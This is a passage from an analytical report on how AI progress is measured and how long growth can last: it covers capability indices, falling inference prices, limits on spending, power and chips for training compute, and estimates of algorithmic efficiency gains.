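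*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o3 and an earlier reasoning model, o1, all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026, a difference of 0.002 amounts to about a month of progress. The 22-point difference in capability amounts to more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with three versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

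These scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to unofficial notes on Epoch AI, they are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. But the public index gives nearly the same result, with 128.8 for the original GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

OpenAI's score on the public ECI rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 153 with GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining differed little between the two models, so anyone who followed only the loss would have thought that OpenAI's progress had almost stopped.

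The ECI may exaggerate the difference, though. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with answers a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems, so some of o3's advantage over GPT-4o could be specific to problems of this kind. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, which is one reason to doubt that limits on loss alone would hold AI back.

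### The price of a fixed score

To measure the price of AI, researchers choose a benchmark and a target score. The cost of running a model on a question is the number of tokens it processes times the developer's price per token. The price at each date is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches the target, and the trend in that price shows how quickly a given ability is getting cheaper.

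The 13-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 is an average of such trends on five benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives it as about 47% a quarter, which leaves the price after a year at about 8% (0.53⁴) of what it was. Single cases can differ a lot from this average. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a rate of at least 80-fold a year.

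Hardware explains only a small part of the decline in prices. Even if prices fully reflected the 1.49-fold yearly increase in computation per dollar, other causes, such as smaller models, better software and competition between sellers, would have to account for the remaining factor of almost 9 a year.

Falling prices don't always reflect better technology, because a company can also cut its price by accepting a lower profit or a loss. But 13-fold annual declines compound to about 2,200-fold over three years, and lower profit margins can hardly explain more than a small part of that. Tuning models to benchmarks is a more serious concern, because a cheap model may match an expensive one on a benchmark and do worse on everything else. Using five benchmarks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The measure also covers only the price of using a finished model, not the cost of training it,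 and it can't detect new abilities, because a score that no model has reached has no price. Prices could therefore keep falling for years after the best models stopped improving.

### What a steady pace means

Whether progress is steady depends on the unit of measurement. In this invented example, the ECI rises by 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every six months. The last column gives the score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 171 ECI points.

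| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 hours | 5% |
| 1 | 164 | 8 hours | 27% |
| 2 | 178 | 32 hours | 73% |
| 3 | 192 | 128 hours | 95% |

All three columns describe the same models. The models' ECI scores rise by the same amount every year, while their yearly gain in hours grows from 6 to 24 to 96. On the single benchmark, they gain 22 percentage points, then 46, then 22 again, so progress appears to speed up and then slow sharply.

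The ECI can therefore rise in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, partly because of how the index works. In the formula for the expected score, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. In the example, the odds on the benchmark rise about 7-fold every year while the ECI rises in a straight line. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon when comparing it with other measures, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line. On this logarithmic scale, the two series have behaved similarly, and Epoch AI found that both sped up in 2024.

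The choice of unit also affects what counts as a slowdown. Suppose that after year 2 the doubling time in the example lengthened from six months to a year. The horizon would then grow from 32 to 64 hours in year 3. That gain of 32 hours is larger than the previous year's 24, even though the growth rate would have fallen by half. People who mainly want longer tasks done might not notice this slowdown in the growth rate.

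### Choosing a measure

The price of reaching a fixed score is the best of the four measures for comparing AI with technology in general, because a percentage fall in price means the same thing for any technology. Statistics on batteries or total factor productivity have no equivalent of the ECI's 14 points a year. But a fast fall in price doesn't mean that AI will keep gaining new abilities.

The ECI is better for judging whether the most capable models are still improving, since it covers many skills and changes only gradually when one benchmark saturates. The time horizon is better for the narrower question of whether AI can take over longer pieces of work, especially in software. It is therefore most relevant to whether AI will speed up its own development, although Naam's comparison is a good reason to check it against data from real work.

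Pretraining loss is most useful for checking whether more training compute, better data and better algorithms still improve pretraining. A plateau in the loss would suggest that one source of progress was weakening, but between 2023 and 2025 other sources made up for it.

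## How long AI computing power can outgrow the economy

Developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year while the world economy has grown by about 3% a year. How long they can keep this up depends on where the extra computation comes from. For a company that rents its chips, the compute that goes into one model is the product of four things:

training compute = yearly spending on chips × computation per dollar × share of the chips used for the run × length of the run in years

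Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power. Todd puts the rent for an H100 at around $2 an hour. At 40% of full speed, the chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the company uses a quarter of its chips for one 100-day run, the run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

The growth rates of the four factors multiply in the same way. Computation per dollar has recently grown 1.49-fold a year, and Epoch AI found that the training runs of notable models have become about 20% longer every year since 2010. The cost of a frontier run has grown about 3.5-fold a year, partly because longer runs cost more. Dividing by 1.2 to remove the effect of length leaves a factor of about 2.9, which comes from larger budgets and larger shares of the chips.

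Only computation per dollar comes from the wider technological trend. The other three factors depend on what AI companies and their investors decide, and two of them have a maximum. A company can't use more than 100% of its chips for a training run, and it needs some of them to serve customers and run experiments. Training runs are unlikely to last more than a year, because methods improve so quickly that a developer would rather start again with better ones. If runs start at 100 days and get 20% longer every year, they will reach that length in seven years.

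The factors also affect one another. If companies order chips faster than manufacturers can make them, prices rise, and part of the growth in spending covers the higher prices instead of adding computation. According to Todd, the price of computation used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026.

### The spending ceiling

The argument that the current growth has to end goes like this:

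1. Training compute can grow only if spending, computation per dollar, the share of chips in a run or the length of a run grows.
2. The share and the length have a maximum, so they can't provide growth forever.
3. Spending on AI compute can't exceed some fraction of world output, so in the long run it can't grow faster than the economy.
4. Therefore the growth of training compute must eventually fall to the growth of computation per dollar times the growth of the economy, or about 1.53-fold a year at current rates.

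The argument works for any fraction in the third premise, even 100%, so the disagreement is about timing. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The table continues this trend, with world output held at a round $120 trillion.

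| Third quarter of | Anthropic's yearly compute spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | 0.03% |
| 2027 | $160 billion | 0.13% |
| 2028 | $640 billion | 0.5% |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion | 2% |
| 2030 | $10 trillion | 9% |
| 2031 | $41 trillion | 34% |

Spending passes 1% of world output after about two and a half years, in early 2029. At fourfold growth a year, it would reach a ceiling ten times higher only 20 months later. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, about threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. At threefold growth, its spending would pass 1% of world output about three years later.

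If yearly growth fell from 5-fold to 1.53-fold, each doubling would take 3.8 times as long, so an increase that used to take six years would take about 23. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post based on the chip counts of past and planned training runs, similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that six years of scaling would take 20 to 25 years.

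The slowdown would be gradual, because chips last for several years and the total stock keeps growing after spending levels off. Suppose the computing power of newly bought chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and then spending stops growing. Chips keep getting cheaper, so the same money buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

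The leading developers can also outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

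After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to raise its spending 2.7-fold a year to quadruple its computing power annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend about $19 trillion in 2030, or a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

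### Can AI pay for a higher ceiling?

AI may speed up economic growth, but that would help less than one might expect. If the world economy grew by 20% a year instead of 3% and AI's share of it stayed constant, compute would grow 1.49 × 1.2, or about 1.8-fold a year. For compute to grow fourfold a year at a constant share, the economy would have to grow 2.7-fold a year.

Revenue matters more in the next few years, because it determines how large a share of the economy investors are willing to put into AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its stock market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted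 losses widen*). Together the two companies took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion on an annual basis. To pay for compute worth 1% of world output from sales alone, they would need at least eleven times as much revenue.

At their current growth rates, that wouldn't take long. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but that still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, faster than its spending on compute is growing. OpenAI's revenue rose by around 50% in the quarter. Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But companies this large rarely grow this fast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

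Demand doesn't seem to be limiting the growth of computing power so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens people want from AI models grows about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, which includes the short summaries in its search results. Still, it fits with the rise in chip prices in 2026. A shortage lets AI companies charge more, but it also raises their costs.

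Because of those costs, profits are still small or missing. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to more than $10.9 billion in the third, when the company spent over two dollars for every dollar it earned. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

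Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Rijo notes that the commitments extend over about two decades. Spread evenly, they come to about $45 billion a year, hardly more than the company already spends, so they are not necessarily a bet on continued fast growth. The actual payments could still rise steeply in the early years. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Even with no revenue, that would pay for about 16 months of compute at fourfold yearly growth.

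The companies that own the largest data centers are under more financial strain than is apparent from their profits. The Decoder cites an estimate that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23%. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon had $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. These companies can still borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares in 2026. But as they rely more on outside money, compute growth depends more on investors' confidence.

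Lenders were confident about AI in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, a specially created company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such backing, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Five data center projects borrowed another $15.2 billion with similar support from Google.

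Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for deals of this size, since some lenders were willing to take the risk even without a guarantee. It may not hold if the arrangement is scaled up tenfold, because Broadcom and Google earn money from the same boom as Anthropic. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, many borrowers could stop paying at once, just when their guarantors' own sales were falling.

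Investors have also become more nervous since then. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall of November 5 partly to worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but two bad months don't show that companies will cut their orders.

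### Power, chips and data movement

Even with unlimited money, a company can only buy what exists. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be physically possible by 2030. It considered electric power, chip production, delays in moving data between chips, and the supply of training data. For each, it projected the supply in 2030, worked out how much one company could use for one run, and converted that into FLOP, assuming a run of two to nine months. It concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible. The table gives the ranges for the three physical limits and leaves out training data, which is a separate problem. Chips are counted by how many H100s they equal in speed.

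| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power on a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest of these limits. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,000 chips, each of which needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, developers to double that by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6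 gigawatts (GW).

To see whether one company could get that much, the researchers started with the roughly 40 GW that all US data centers could draw in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would get 8 GW, slightly more than enough. It would probably have to be spread across several sites, because few places can supply more than 5 GW. Developers would need very fast data links between the sites, but Epoch AI considered these much easier to get than the power.

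More recent figures suggest that this estimate was cautious. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would have twice the power needed for such a run three years earlier than estimated, though it would also need power to serve customers. Its capacity growth would still slow slightly, from threefold a year to 2.5-fold.

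The price of electricity is unlikely to keep companies from building AI data centers. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a company can afford to pay well above the usual rate for power if it gets it sooner. Getting enough power in time is harder. Epoch AI thought new gas or solar plants could provide a lot more power within three to five years of a decision to build them, though local votes against data centers could add delays. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centers for a 6 GW run would cost about $230 billion. Anthropic alone would be spending that much a year by early 2028 if its current trend continued.

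Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data very quickly, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two as the bottlenecks in 2025, when there were enough processors. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has grown from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. Manufacturers can expand memory and packaging only by building factories, which takes years.

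A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 22 million H100-equivalents, by the researchers' conversion. That is slightly more than all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million. If this stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need less than 3% of it. But by then buyers would have to spend several trillion dollars a year on chips and data centers. So if chips become scarce, it may be because nobody wants to finance that many.

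In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples layer by layer, and then the algorithm works backward through the layers to adjust the weights. The delays in moving data arise because each layer has to wait for the one before it and the chips have to exchange results along the way. Adding chips lets a developer process a larger batch, but it can't shorten a step below some minimum time. If that minimum were two seconds, a nine-month run would have room for at most 12 million steps. Larger batches make each step more useful only up to a point, so there is a limit to how much computation a run can use productively in a given time. Epoch AI put that limit at 15 to 500 times the size of the 2030 run, so it shouldn't matter this decade.

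A later Epoch AI analysis, commissioned by Google DeepMind, also found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck up to 2030. Google stands to benefit from that conclusion, but construction has so far kept pace with the projection.

### What developers have built since 2024

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly 6-fold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has since slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, however, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

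The largest data centers have grown faster than the world's total AI computing power. The computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The first Colossus data center, built by Elon Musk's AI company, had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024. Meta's Prometheus reached the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July. Part of this growth comes from putting more of the world's chips in one place. That can go much further, because the largest site held only about 2% of the total at the end of 2025.

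Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of 10 months for the highest electric power at any one site, or 2.3-fold growth a year. Computation grew 3.3-fold a year, so computation per watt at these sites rose about 1.4-fold a year. The 2024 estimate assumed only 1.28-fold, so power may be less of a constraint than it seemed then. But these figures cover only two years, and a single new generation of chips can account for most of the gain over such a short period.

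The sites planned for the next two years fall below the trend. The largest in Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, which is planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months from July 2026, it would be about 6.5 million by then. The planned sites imply a doubling time of about ten months. Companies may have unannounced plans, but large projects also tend to finish late.

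A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP still looks possible around 2030. A single site would have the necessary 22 million H100-equivalents in early 2029 if computing power per site keeps doubling every seven months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every ten months. The run would use about 210 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, a scale developers would reach in the summer of 2030 if training compute grows fourfold a year. The financial ceiling could therefore become a problem at about the same time as the physical limits.

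### Longer waits for larger projects

Compute growth could also slow before it reaches any ceiling, because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a new chip factory takes years. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from the decision to invest until the computing power is ready, at different levels of investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
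|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to lead times. This slows growth if investors wait to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next, larger one. Companies could avoid the slowdown by ordering everything earlier, but investors have good reason to wait, because a mistaken investment of several hundred billion dollars would be ruinous. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in mid-2025, and its compute spending had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth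 of compute around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

The analysis gives several reasons the effect could be smaller. Musk's company built the first Colossus in 122 days, although data centers of that size usually take up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Better tests of models' commercial value might persuade investors to commit before they see the revenue. Training compute could also keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their chips for training, but this would leave fewer for experiments. Epoch AI was confident only about the direction of the effect.

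Since then, spending has sped up. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is about three times what it spent in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Lenders financed Anthropic's chips and data centers before most of its revenue arrived, which the argument assumes investors won't do. The argument may still hold at a larger scale, since nobody has yet had to build new chip factories for a single AI company. The longer doubling time of the planned data centers is weak evidence that lead times are beginning to matter.

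### The prediction from 2022

An earlier forecast of this kind shows how hard it is to get the timing right. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation in training as a famous model from 2012. The report warned that this growth could not last, for three reasons: training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors.

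They were right that growth would slow. A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would have risen roughly 40,000-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The estimated rise is only about 3,100-fold, although uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra's training compute is large enough to explain most of the difference.

But the practical conclusion CSET drew from this has held up poorly. It expected researchers to shift from using ever more compute to better algorithms and more specialized methods, and it advised governments to emphasize talent over computing power. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept buying more chips. All three obstacles were real, but companies paid to overcome them. Investors covered the higher costs, manufacturers expanded production, and the traffic jams didn't stop companies from building larger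 systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems that each contain more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars to build.

AI developers may not be able to repeat their recent growth in spending. In 2022, even the largest spent a tiny fraction of world output on compute, so they could increase their budgets many times over with little effect on the rest of the economy. Anthropic's spending rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the autumn of 2026. Another 90-fold increase would bring that one company's spending to $3.6 trillion a year, about 3% of world output.

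## Better algorithms, and whether they depend on more computing power

If spending on chips levels off, effective compute can still grow as long as algorithmic efficiency does. The best-known estimate is that this efficiency triples each year. At that rate, five years of better methods would do as much for AI as a 243-fold increase in training compute. But methods would have to keep improving that fast without larger training runs, and recent experiments suggest that much of the past improvement depended on larger runs.

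### Comparing old and new methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing scaling curves, which show how performance rises with training compute when the methods stay the same. The gap between the curves for the old and new methods gives the gain in efficiency. A single number can describe this gain only if the curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale, meaning that the new methods save the same factor of compute at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows with compute.

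A company can measure its own curves by training models of several sizes. Outsiders mostly have to work from published models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to do this. They can choose a level of performance, find the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time.

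The standard historical estimate comes from a statistical model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on the same few collections of text. They started from a formula for pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters on the right are constants. A larger network or more data reduces the loss L, but never below E. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like a larger network and a larger dataset, both growing exponentially over time, and searched for the growth rates that best fit the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If better methods doubled the effective size of the network every 24 months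 and that of the dataset every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The actual estimate was close to that, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, methods become 2.7 times as efficient every year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They warned that some innovations may help only at large scale and that others may stop helping at that scale, which would make such an extrapolation unreliable. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

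### Why estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

Later estimates are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of 243 and the high end to almost 800 million.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year, based on a trend line fitted to the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three sources with estimates of about 3 or 4, including a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

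The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, whereas MIRI's figure includes the later refinement of models. Including refinement makes a large difference, because early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

Catching up is also easier than advancing. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but it doesn't let anybody go beyond that level with the same compute. It can't explain all the high estimates, because some studies exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

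Estimates of how much algorithms contribute also depend on the benchmark and target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because old methods reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, old methods might need an impractically large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

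The data are also thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too soon to measure a long trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, algorithms would become about 240 million (5¹²) times more efficient in a year. The statistical models avoid such implausible results but need strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues in effect assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, and a later critique found that this could make their estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

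Comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers from how scores on that test rise with compute that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. This is only one comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that the lower estimates are at least plausible.

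The higher estimates are hard to reconcile with how little some designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are variants of the same basic network. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold over that period. Better training data could explain part of such a gain, and another part may come from innovations that became more valuable as developers increased training compute.

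### Taking a modern model apart

A *scale-dependent algorithm* hardly helps a small model but helps a large one a lot. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range, instead helps models of every size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They mainly studied the transition from the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all language models use today. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running memory, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together and can relate any of them directly to the ones before it.

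First they took a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million weights, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
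| Positional encoding, which keeps track of word order | rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function, which each unit applies to its input | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments | several common versions | under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once (all but the optimizer), the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, although multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

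The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale. For three other improvements, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from the literature:

- up to 3 times for better data
- 2 times for mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the network work on each token
- about 1.6 times for better ways of dividing text into tokens.

Everything together comes to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

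### Gains that grow with compute

The researchers therefore trained LSTMs, old-style transformers and modern transformers at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. For each type, they fitted a curve in which the loss above a floor of 1.9 falls as a power of training compute. The exponent, which determines how steeply the loss falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the old-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The curves for the two transformers are thus almost parallel, while the LSTM's is clearly flatter.

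The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. According to the fitted curves, the advantage slightly more than doubles whenever training compute grows tenfold.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between a larger network and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of it into the network, so a developer with ten times the compute would have made the network 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found in their study of a model named Chinchilla that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results in the range OpenAI had tested, but the difference grows at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the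 newer rule using published formulas and did not train models to test it.

They then extrapolated all the gains to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of network and data | 3.7× | 16% |
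| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total. By this estimate, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large as the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, the same innovations would have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law provides in ten years. Developers with a lot of compute have therefore gained far more from the new methods than those with little.

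Measured algorithmic efficiency can rise quickly even when methods are no better than the year before. If a developer trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute, the model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at 2 times.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The main weakness is the extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes. Even with the curves fixed at the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain falls from 3,360 to 485 if the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain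 in every version, so the general conclusion is more reliable than the totals.

The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs. Better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. It treats mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain. But in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimated 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

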